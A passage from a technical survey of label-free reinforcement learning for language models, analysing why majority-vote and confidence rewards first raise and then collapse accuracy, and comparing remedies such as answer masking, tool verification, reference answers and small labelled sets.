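The two kinds of error also affect training differently. When there are only two answers, a wrong pseudo-label reverses the reward of every output in the group, like the whole-group flips that Plesner and colleagues tested. With 31 votes and a policy that is right 60% of the time, the pseudo-label is wrong on 13% of passes, so the average update keeps about 74% of its strength and still favours the right answer. If the policy is right only 40% of the time, the pseudo-label is wrong on 87% of passes. J then averages −0.74, and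 increasing the number of votes to 101 lowers it to −0.96.

Chance errors can become persistent if the vote is close. If a policy is right 52% of the time, the majority of 31 sampled answers is wrong about 41% of the time. A few unlucky updates could push the policy's accuracy below 50%, and from then on the average update would favour the wrong answer. Sampling more answers per vote reduces this risk.

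When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes if the remaining votes are split among several wrong answers. Multiple-choice questions have fewer wrong answers to split those votes. This may be why all four runs in which TTRL ended below its starting accuracy were on multiple-choice benchmarks, though each of these runs also used one of the two smaller general-purpose Qwen models.

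Wang and colleagues' experiments with larger groups fit this account. When they raised the number of outputs from 16 to 32 and 64 on AMC competition problems, the pseudo-labels fluctuated less and accuracy improved more steadily. But in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from raising the number from 8 to 64 with their modified version of voting. The average score over nine benchmarks stayed at 34.4, while each step took five times as long.

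### Why accuracy rises at first

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse what repeated voting does to a single problem. The project was led by Yuxin Zuo, the first author of the TTRL paper. Let p be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer. If an update went all the way to the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β, measured from the current policy, the new probability would be

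p′ = p · exp(1/β) / ( p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p )

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% probability rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates cover only part of this distance. He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability p converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and p rises at every step. A rise at every step would not by itself force p to 1, so the result describes full updates better than partial ones. The policy ends up always giving the answer it preferred at the start, which He and colleagues call sharpening.

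A KL penalty measured from the fixed base policy would stop the process earlier, at 64% in this example. But the penalties used in practice are much weaker. Raising an answer's probability from 40% to 100% requires a KL divergence of 0.92. At β = 0.005, the value Ye and colleagues used, the penalty for this is less than 0.005, while the expected reward rises by 0.6.

Sharpening improves accuracy when the vote is right more often than a single sample. Ye and colleagues' test-time experiments show both this gain and its drawback. The next table averages their results on five sets of mathematics problems. Under "Several attempts", a problem counts as solved if at least one of 4 to 16 outputs is correct.

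| Model | One attempt, before | One attempt, after voting | Several attempts, before | Several attempts, after voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.3% | 38.0% | 49.6% | 47.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.6% | 33.2% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7% | 46.9% | 56.8% | 52.2% |

All three policies became more reliable but solved fewer different problems. In an extreme case, after training, Llama scored 6.67% on AIME 2024 with either one attempt or 16, which means that it always solved the same 2 of the 30 problems and never solved the others. Llama's overall average fell from 36.9 to 35.1 entirely because its scores for several attempts fell. Ye and colleagues describe this as a fall in single-attempt accuracy, but their figures show that single-attempt accuracy rose.

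He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, to look for sharpening on individual problems. The reward was the average log-probability of the output's tokens, not a majority vote. In 22 cases, training did not change whether the model's most probable answer was correct. In the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

Training on one problem can still help with another. He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems for which the highest-reward output was mostly wrong, and two other problems went from wrong to right. Those two were the ones that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so they were favourable test cases. Wang and colleagues also found that trained policies solved a few problems on which the initial vote had been wrong, so the accuracy of the initial vote does not strictly limit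 the accuracy of the trained policy.

### Why accuracy then falls

Sharpening alone cannot explain a collapse. If every problem kept its original majority answer, accuracy would move toward that of the initial vote and stay there. For accuracy to fall to near zero, some majority answers must change from right to wrong during training.

Ye and colleagues recorded this collapse in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which they trained with majority voting on 7,500 problems from MATH. Accuracy on the sampled outputs fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996. The maximum reward appears to be 2, with one point for matching the vote and one for a readable answer.

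By the end, the policy answered "1" to almost every problem. About 2.4% of the problems do have 1 as their answer, which accounts for the remaining accuracy. One problem asked for the sum of the positions of a graph's two vertical asymptotes. A model trained by voting correctly found −2/3 and −1 and added them to get −5/3, but gave 1 as its final answer.

The feedback loop works like this:

1. The policy uses the same weights for every problem, so an update that makes "1" more likely as the answer to one problem also makes it slightly more likely elsewhere.
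2. "1" starts to win votes on problems where the right answer had only a narrow lead.
3. Those votes reward "1" again, including on problems where it is wrong.
4. Once every output says "1", all the advantages are zero, so nothing pushes the policy back.

Ye and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified model in which each possible answer has one bias term shared by all problems. They also found that KL divergence rose sharply on the answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning tokens. Changing the answer is an easy way to increase agreement, because it takes only a few tokens and the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning before them. A policy that always gives the same answer reaches the same degenerate maximum as one that always produces the same translation.

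Better training settings seem to delay the collapse but not prevent it. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a large set of mathematics problems, and compared rewards from majority voting with rewards based on the true answers. Majority voting did as well or better at first, but later its reward kept rising while the reward's accuracy and the test scores fell.

They also varied the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of outputs for majority voting and four other rewards that come from the model itself. Nearly all the settings eventually lowered accuracy. When they combined the settings that had made training most stable, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

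He et al. think the timing of collapse depends mainly on how well the model's initial preferences match the right answers. They therefore propose the number of training steps before collapse as a test of a model that takes little compute, and report that it predicts how much the model will gain from reinforcement learning.

A stronger base model makes the decline milder. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-14B-Base started at 76.3%, rose to 79.8% with majority voting and ended at 75.1% after ten passes through the data. It lost its entire gain but did not fall to near zero. None of these studies tested a model close in size to the leading models of 2026.

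The studies disagree about whether training on a small set of problems avoids collapse. He et al. conclude that it does, even when the initial majority is wrong on every problem, because the policy changes only locally. They therefore consider test-time training a safe use of voting. But in experiments by Wang et al., two models collapsed on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. For one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, nearly all the pseudo-labels were wrong throughout. Agreement among the outputs approached 100% while accuracy fell to zero.

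That model was right only 0.8% of the time before training, and the training budget allowed 240 passes through the problems. A small dataset may be safe for a better model or a shorter run, but these results show that a small dataset alone is not enough to prevent collapse.

### When the right answer can still win

Lin and colleagues tracked the vote on individual problems to see when the right answer disappeared. Among the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had lost or still could not solve by the end of training, the right answer won the vote about 58% of the time at the start but almost never in the final third. Once the policy got worse at a problem, it rarely recovered. They call the early period, when the right answer can still win, the correct-answer extinction window.

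Lin and colleagues chose these problems for their poor final results, so some decline was inevitable. The starting figure is more informative because it shows that the vote was initially right more often than not, which means many of the later errors were new.

They also propose a warning sign that can be measured without reference answers. The flip rate is the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. It peaked early, then fell before the drop in accuracy was visible. In the Llama run, the correct answer made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it had fallen. But the flip rate also falls when votes settle on correct answers, so a fall doesn't show whether the majority answer is correct.

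Lin and colleagues report that, across three models and two benchmarks, 21.6% of problems deteriorated and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Most of the deterioration was in weaker models. On MATH-500, 53.8% of problems deteriorated for Llama, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

The Llama figure is hard to believe. Lin and colleagues say that accuracy on the deteriorating problems fell by an average of 63 percentage points. If 53.8% of problems lost that much, overall accuracy would fall by about 34 points, but they report that it rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, even though the only group of problems with a gain made up 0.2% of the total. Elsewhere in the paper, the share of deteriorating problems for this model and benchmark is about 60%, which makes the mismatch larger. The falling scores for several attempts in Ye and colleagues' experiments support the general claim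 that voting makes policies unable to solve some problems they could solve before, but the reported ratio of 31 lost problems for each one learned needs independent confirmation.

### Rewarding confidence instead of agreement

A policy can also be rewarded for confidence in a single output, which avoids the need to extract and compare answers. Self-certainty, one such reward, measures how far the policy's predictions are from a uniform guess:

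r(x, y) = average over the tokens of y of KL( U ‖ π )

U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and π is the policy's distribution for the next token. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 60% and 40% give a reward of 0.02, while 90% and 10% give 0.51. The reward is the same whether the policy is confident about the right token or the wrong one.

In He and colleagues' comparison of five rewards, self-certainty and majority voting deteriorated most slowly. Three other confidence rewards failed in ways that follow from their formulas:

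- Rewarding the probability of the whole output led to very short answers. If each token has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens have a joint probability of 0.35 and a hundred have 0.00003.
- Two rewards based on average entropy led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict and lowers the average.

In Ye and colleagues' tests of three models, self-certainty averaged 0.5 to 2.9 points below majority voting across nine benchmarks, even though they used the best checkpoint for each method that later collapsed. In a longer run, the model trained with self-certainty ended up confidently repeating itself. Wang and colleagues tested RENT, which rewards low entropy, and 11 of its 30 runs collapsed, compared with three for TTRL. RENT drew 8 outputs per problem while TTRL drew 32, so the comparison isn't quite even.

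### What remedies without outside information can repair

Suppose a policy answers 12 on 80% of its attempts and 15 on the rest. The samples look the same whether the true answer is 12 or 15. Any rule that uses only those samples will do the same thing in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. Wang and colleagues likewise say that population-majority bias generally can't be identified without external supervision. Internal remedies can still limit chance errors and stop a popular answer from spreading to other problems.

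Ye and colleagues' method, OM-GRPO, computes the reward from the final answers but masks the answer tokens, leaving them out of the update. The reward therefore directly changes the probability of only the reasoning and formatting tokens. It also replaces the all-or-nothing vote with the share of samples that gave the same answer, which is the consensus score under exact matching.

A further step adds votes with little compute by giving the policy two of its own solutions and having it write only a final answer, without new reasoning. With eight outputs, comparing every pair in both orders adds 56 votes. When one of the two solutions was correct, the policy gave the right answer about 90% of the time. When both were wrong, it picked each about equally often.

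The next table shows average scores on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, instruction following and general knowledge:

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Self-certainty | 29.8 | 28.4 | 41.0 |
| Majority voting | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Co-Reward | 34.7 | 30.5 | 41.3 |
| OM-GRPO | 35.2 | 31.2 | 43.3 |
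| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

OM-GRPO came within 0.7 points of training on true answers for every model. Its lead over the other methods is sometimes small, but its practical advantage is larger than the table shows. This is because Ye and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best validation score for methods that later collapsed, and a developer without true answers could not identify that checkpoint.

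Removing the mask lowered the average by 0.5 to 1.1 points and brought the collapse back. With partial masking, training was stable when answer tokens received a quarter of the usual update, slowly deteriorated at half, and quickly collapsed at three quarters. With full masking, Qwen3-14B-Base ended its ten passes (about 580 updates) at 80.3%, just below its peak of 80.6%. The most stable run by He and colleagues lasted about 1,000 updates, although with fewer problems per update, so it is unclear whether masking prevents collapse or only postpones it.

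Ye and colleagues also prove that masking stops the reward from acting directly on the answer tokens. They present this as a proof that masking prevents collapse, but the probabilities of those tokens can still change, because the reasoning and the answer depend on the same weights. And if the majority is wrong, training still rewards the reasoning that led to the wrong answer.

They do report progress on problems that the policy seemed unable to solve. For 3,795 problems, none of the first eight outputs was correct, yet the cumulative share solved during training reached about 65%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the policy may already have been able to solve many of these problems some of the time. A policy that is right 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row. The cumulative share also includes problems that the policy solved once but later failed.

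Masking requires an answer that is separate from the reasoning. In a translation, the whole output is the answer, so masking it would leave nothing to train on. For a writing task, Ye and colleagues had the model put its reasoning and its answer in separate sections, and rewarded low entropy in the answer. Without masking, nearly every answer became three dots. With masking, the model recovered from an early drop and scored 4.04, compared with 3.52 for the unmasked model just before it collapsed. They give no benchmark score for the untrained model, so these results are stronger evidence that masking stabilizes training than that it improves writing.

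Wang and colleagues' method, PC-Dr.DPO, relies less on the pseudo-label when the vote is close. It pairs outputs that match the pseudo-label with outputs that don't, then trains on the pairs with a modified DPO loss. It sets each problem's temperature to β = 2κ, where κ is the share of outputs that gave the most common answer. Each pair gets a weight proportional to ν^(1/β), where ν is the probability that the current policy gives to the pair's ordering. When the vote is close, β is small and the weight shifts to pairs that the policy already orders as the pseudo-label does, which produce smaller updates.

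Suppose two pairs have ν = 0.6 and 0.4. With a unanimous vote, β is 2 and the weights are 55% and 45%. With κ = 0.25, β is 0.5 and the weights are 69% and 31%. The limit on the size of the update falls by only about 6%.

The effect in training is probably even smaller. At the start of each round, the policy is identical to the one it is compared with, so ν is 0.5 for every pair and the temperature makes no difference until the policy changes. If one output then becomes 2.7 times as probable relative to the other, ν rises only to 0.525 at the settings Wang and colleagues used.

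In an ablation on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, varying the temperature improved accuracy from 42.0% to 45.8% on AMC and from 72.3% to 73.3% on MATH-500. These results have no error bars, and AMC has only 83 problems.

Wang and colleagues report that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the strongest of three other methods in 24 of 30 combinations. Of these, 18 were clear wins, four were ties, and two were cases in which all four methods collapsed. PC-Dr.DPO did prevent some of TTRL's worst failures. On the MMLU-Pro questions where TTRL fell to 10.9%, PC-Dr.DPO rose to 45.3%.

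The method also stores a problem's outputs the first time they all agree. If a later vote gives a different answer, the method trains on the stored outputs instead. For Llama on MATH-500, this raised final accuracy from 56.3% to 58.4%. However, it protects the first unanimous answer even if that answer is wrong.

**Acting before the vote settles.** Lin and colleagues' method, TTRL-Guard, treats each problem according to its flip rate. While the majority answer keeps changing, TTRL-Guard reduces the reward and gives a small reward to other answers with at least a quarter of the votes. Once a contested vote has settled, it skips some updates. Its average accuracy was higher than TTRL's by 5.1 points for Llama, 3.2 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 2.1 for Qwen3-4B.

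TTRL-Guard can keep a right answer in contention for longer, but once a wrong answer has won, skipping updates only limits further damage. The method also skips updates on problems where the right answer won. Lin and colleagues say that it works best when the policy initially solves 30% to 70% of problems, and that its settings may need tuning for each dataset.

Co-Reward, introduced by Zhang and colleagues in 2025, samples answers to a question and to a paraphrase of it, then uses the majority answer to each version as the pseudo-label for the other. This can expose errors that depend on the wording. If the policy makes the same mistake on both versions, however, the two votes agree and the mistake goes undetected.

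The results for Co-Reward are mixed. In Ye and colleagues' table, it beat majority voting by 2.1 points on Qwen3-1.7B-Base but fell slightly behind on the other two models. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it beat TTRL in only 2 of 30 combinations, and three runs of each method collapsed.

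## Adding outside evidence to agreement

A developer can't tell from a policy's samples that its usual answer is wrong, and more training data may not help. Wang and colleagues derive an error bound for training on majority votes, and one of its terms measures how much the pseudo-labels differ from true preferences. That term can stay the same size no matter how many training pairs the developer adds.

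The missing information has to come from another source, such as a reward model too weak to trust alone, a program that can check a calculation, or trusted answers to some of the prompts.

### Combining consensus with a weak reward model

Best-of-N with a poor reward model is prone to overoptimisation. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, add the consensus score to the reward. Their method, MBR-BoN, draws N outputs and returns the one with the highest value of

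R(x, y) + β · [ u(y, y₁) + … + u(y, y_N) ] / N

R is the reward model's score, and β sets the weight of consensus. With β = 0 this is best-of-N, and with a very large β it becomes MBR decoding.

The consensus term keeps the choice near the base policy in Wasserstein distance, which also appeared in the regret bound for MBR decoding. Here, the cost of moving probability between two texts is the negative of their utility. A policy that always returns y has all its probability on one text, so the only way to match the N samples is to move 1/N to each. The total cost is the negative of the consensus score, so the output with the highest consensus is the closest to the samples.

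By contrast, the KL divergence for a policy that always returns y is minus the log-probability of that exact text, so a KL penalty gives the output "Yes I'll do it." no credit for being close to "Yes I will do it." Best-of-N with this penalty improved only marginally on plain best-of-N.

In the earlier four-translation table, mistranslation A has a consensus score of 0.70 and the correct translation D has 0.425. Suppose a reward model gives A 0.6 and D 0.8. MBR-BoN then returns D if β is below 0.73. Suppose another output has the same consensus score as D but exploits the reward model to get a reward 0.5 higher than A's. A beats this output only if β is above 1.8, but then A also beats D. The consensus term penalises unusual outputs whether they are good or bad. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, it also can't offset a reward error larger than β.

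Jinnai and colleagues tested MBR-BoN with up to 128 outputs per prompt. They used three reward models as proxies and a stronger one, Eurus, as the gold reward model. The proxies' rank correlations with Eurus were between 0.32 and 0.40. MBR-BoN scored higher on Eurus than both best-of-N and MBR decoding in most settings, though the paper shows these gains only in graphs. DPO also produced a better policy when MBR-BoN rather than best-of-N selected the preferred outputs.

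The advantage depended on the reward model. When the proxy and the gold model were closely related, with a correlation of 0.66, the best β was near zero and consensus added almost nothing. When the same proxy was paired with gold models at correlations of 0.20 and 0.29, the best β was between 0.1 and 1. Correlation doesn't fully explain the difference, because a proxy trained on 4,000 noise-free labels gained nothing from consensus, although a proxy with that much data had a correlation of only 0.36 with its gold model. Best-of-N depends mainly on the top of the ranking, which a correlation over all outputs may describe poorly.

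Consensus added little computing time. On one T4 GPU, generating 128 outputs took 134 seconds, scoring them took 0.1 seconds and computing consensus from sentence embeddings took 2 seconds. Choosing β was harder, because the best value ranged from 0.05 to 20 and finding it required gold scores on separate prompts. Tuning β on ten such prompts was enough to beat best-of-N. Jinnai and colleagues tried 23 values of β, so with ten prompts a developer without a gold model would need people to rate at most 230 outputs.

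### Giving verified answers more votes

For mathematics, a program can often supply the outside evidence. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, change how TTRL picks its pseudo-label. In their method, T³RL:

1. A language model, the verifier, reads each output and writes a short Python program to recompute the answer.
2. An interpreter runs the program, and the output passes if the result matches its answer.
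3. Each output that passes counts as ω votes instead of one. The main setting discussed here is ω = 5.
4. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label, and training continues as in TTRL.

In the earlier example, five outputs gave 12, two gave 15 and one gave 9. If only the two outputs that gave 15 pass, 15 wins by ten votes to five. If two of the outputs that gave 12 also pass by mistake, 12 wins again by thirteen votes to ten.

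Such mistakes are common. A 1.5-billion-parameter verifier gave the right verdict on 73.2% of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's outputs. It passed only about half of the correct outputs, and the reported rates imply that it also passed a little over a fifth of the wrong ones. A correct output therefore carries about 3.1 votes on average and a wrong one about 1.9. With two possible answers and the same error rates on every problem, the right answer needs about 38% of the samples to win instead of 50%, so the check can overturn a narrow wrong majority but not a large one.

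By the same calculation, counting only the outputs that pass would lower the threshold to about 30%. In practice this worked less reliably than ω = 5. A likely reason is that error rates vary between problems, so on some problems few or no correct outputs pass.

The share of problems with a wrong majority rose sharply with difficulty, but the check changed fewer votes on the harder benchmarks. It changed the pseudo-label on 12.9% of MATH-500 problems, 10.8% of AMC problems and 5.4% of AIME 2024 problems, and not every change was necessarily a correction. The next table gives accuracy in percent after TTRL and then after T³RL:

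| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 → 20.8 | 48.9 → 50.9 | 73.0 → 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.5 → 4.1 | 28.6 → 30.7 | 63.2 → 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4 → 40.0 | 71.7 → 74.2 | 88.4 → 89.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 7.5 → 8.3 | 16.9 → 19.9 | 40.0 → 42.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.3 → 17.1 | 31.3 → 34.2 | 61.6 → 63.3 |

Many of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs, but all 15 are positive. The average gain is 2.8 points on AIME, 2.5 on AMC and 1.7 on MATH-500. Some of the TTRL figures come from the original TTRL paper, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gains.

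Running the code accounts for about half of the largest gain. On AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 18.3% when the verifier judged outputs without running code and 20.8% when it ran code. With the policy as its own verifier, the model reached only 16.7%. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B, the policy's own checks worked almost as well as the separate verifier's.

A verifier can also be too weak to help. When the verifier and the policy each had 0.5 billion parameters, average accuracy was 14.3%, compared with 15.7% for TTRL. The verifier often wrote a program that just printed the answer it was supposed to check, so wrong answers passed easily.

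An exact check improves accuracy far more. On logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie, majority voting lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%. When the verifier instead translated each solution into constraints for a logic solver, accuracy rose to 78.5%.

With 64 outputs per problem, T³RL used 61% more tokens than TTRL. But with 16 outputs, it used 60% fewer tokens than TTRL did with 64 and scored higher on AIME (20.0% against 15.8%). Checking samples helped more here than generating more of them. T³RL still needs tasks whose answers a program can check, which rules out most translation and open-ended writing.

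### Comparing every sample with one trusted answer

If a developer has a trusted answer for each prompt, they can score the samples against that answer instead of against one another. In the four-translation example, comparing each output only with あと3分 ranks the correct translation first.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reference Answers*, train policies this way with a method called RefAlign. For each token in the trusted answer y*, BERTScore finds the most similar token in the output y, and the average of these similarities is its recall. The reward is

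R(y, y*) = ( 1 + 1/(C + |y|) ) · recall(y, y*)

where |y| is the output's length in tokens and C is a constant. RefAlign draws a few outputs per prompt, usually two, and subtracts their average reward. It then clips the result and updates the policy without a KL penalty.

Recall rarely falls when an output contains extra text, so it favours long outputs. The factor in front is meant to counter this, but its effect is tiny. With C = 40, the factor is 1.007 for 100 tokens and 1.002 for 400. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their length controls had only a marginal effect.

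They first compared BERTScore with a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 600 prompts. Each method picked one of four responses, and GPT-4o judged the two picks. BERTScore won or tied in about 70% of cases, which sounds better than it is:

| Model that wrote the responses | BERTScore wins | Ties | Reward model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 23.8% | 49.0% | 27.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 20.2% | 53.5% | 26.3% |

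By the same measure, the reward model won or tied in 76% and 80% of cases. The ties include prompts where both methods picked the same response and cases where GPT-4o changed its verdict when the order of the responses changed. Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other language models inside BERTScore. BERTScore won more often than the reward model in only one of the ten combinations, by half a point, even though BERTScore had a trusted answer to compare with and the reward model did not.

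RefAlign did better in training. These are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length:

| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 26.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the trusted answers | 21.0% | 32.5% |
| DPO | 26.8% | 40.3% |
| RefAlign | 31.5% | 38.9% |
| SimPO | 32.1% | 44.7% |

RefAlign made much better use of the trusted answers than fine-tuning did. The comparison with DPO and SimPO is less clear, because a ranking model labelled their pairs, while Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the trusted answers for RefAlign. Some of RefAlign's success may therefore come from the strength of that model. Without the length adjustment, RefAlign's win rate for Llama rises to 47.0%, above SimPO's 40.5%, but its outputs are a third longer.

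The quality of the answers mattered a great deal in a test on 83 harmful requests. GPT-4o compared RefAlign with Beaver-v3.0, a model trained in three rounds with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. With answers from an existing safety dataset, RefAlign lost on harmlessness 75% of the time. With answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it lost 29% of the time, though it also learned from Llama to refuse without offering help.

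RefAlign needs no preference pairs, but it isn't reference-free, because a person or a model must write an answer for every training prompt. Such answers can be worth the effort. In Ichihara and colleagues' translation experiments, training with human references beat every consensus method on average.

### Using a few labels to decide which votes to trust

Answers to a small share of prompts can also help with the rest. *TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) first trains only on labelled problems and records how the policy's success rate on them changes. For each unlabelled problem, it records the share of outputs that match the majority answer. It then trains on the unlabelled problems for which this share has changed in a similar way to the average success rate on the labelled ones.

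Trained with TraPO on 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached an average accuracy of 42.6%. The best method without labels reached 38.3% with 45,000 problems. Compared with training on the labelled problems alone, adding 3,000 unlabelled problems with an entropy reward and no selection raised accuracy by 0.6 points, while TraPO raised it by 3.2, so the selection of unlabelled problems matters.

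But agreement on a wrong answer can grow in the same way as success on a labelled problem. Suppose the success rate on labelled problems rises from 0.4 to 0.5 to 0.6, while a wrong majority's share rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9. The cosine similarity between these two histories, which is the measure TraPO uses, is 0.998 out of a maximum of 1.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *GeoMin* that TraPO finds only about 12.3% of the unlabelled problems with reliable votes. Their method uses labelled problems to learn how the policy's internal activations differ between correct and incorrect outputs. It treats a vote as reliable when the outputs in the majority resemble correct ones and the others resemble incorrect ones. The base model's activations don't separate correct from incorrect outputs well, so training has to start with labelled problems alone.

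GeoMin's selection of problems had an F1 score of 89.0%, which combines the share of selected votes that were right with the share of right votes that were selected. With labels for 10% of the problems, it beat the strongest alternative by 4.1 points on mathematics. TraPO and GeoMin also reportedly beat training on a fully labelled set. Removing labels can't add information, so the fully supervised runs were probably limited by something else, such as the choice of problems or the training settings.

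Selecting reliable votes keeps wrong pseudo-labels out of training but doesn't supply the right answers. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) chooses unlabelled problems for people to label within a fixed budget, then combines those labels with pseudo-labels for the rest. For tasks scored by a language model judge, *Range-GRPO* (2026) uses a small labelled set to turn each score into an interval that reflects its uncertainty.

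### Cost and the errors that remain

The table compares the extra resources these approaches need and the errors they can correct. "Chance variation" means that a small sample happens to favour the wrong output.

| Outside evidence | Extra cost per prompt | Chance variation | Wrong majority | Biased utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model (MBR-BoN) | One reward score per output | Can outweigh it | Overturns it if the reward gap is large enough | Helps if the reward model doesn't share the bias |
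| Code check (T³RL) | One short program per output | Reduces it | Overturns narrow majorities | No graded utility, but the verifier can be biased |
| Trusted answer (RefAlign) | One written answer | Removes it from the comparison | Removes it if the answer is right | Leaves it in place |
| Small labelled set (GeoMin) | Labels for about 10% of prompts | Filters out some bad votes | Filters out some bad votes | Not tested |

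A trusted answer is the most direct way to correct a wrong majority, but it doesn't stop a utility function from overrating certain texts, as BLEURT did with the garbled hotel review. A reward model with different errors could help. In the earlier example, the review's consensus score was 0.08 higher than those of the ordinary translations. If a reward model scored the review one point lower than the translations, MBR-BoN would reject it at any β below about 12.
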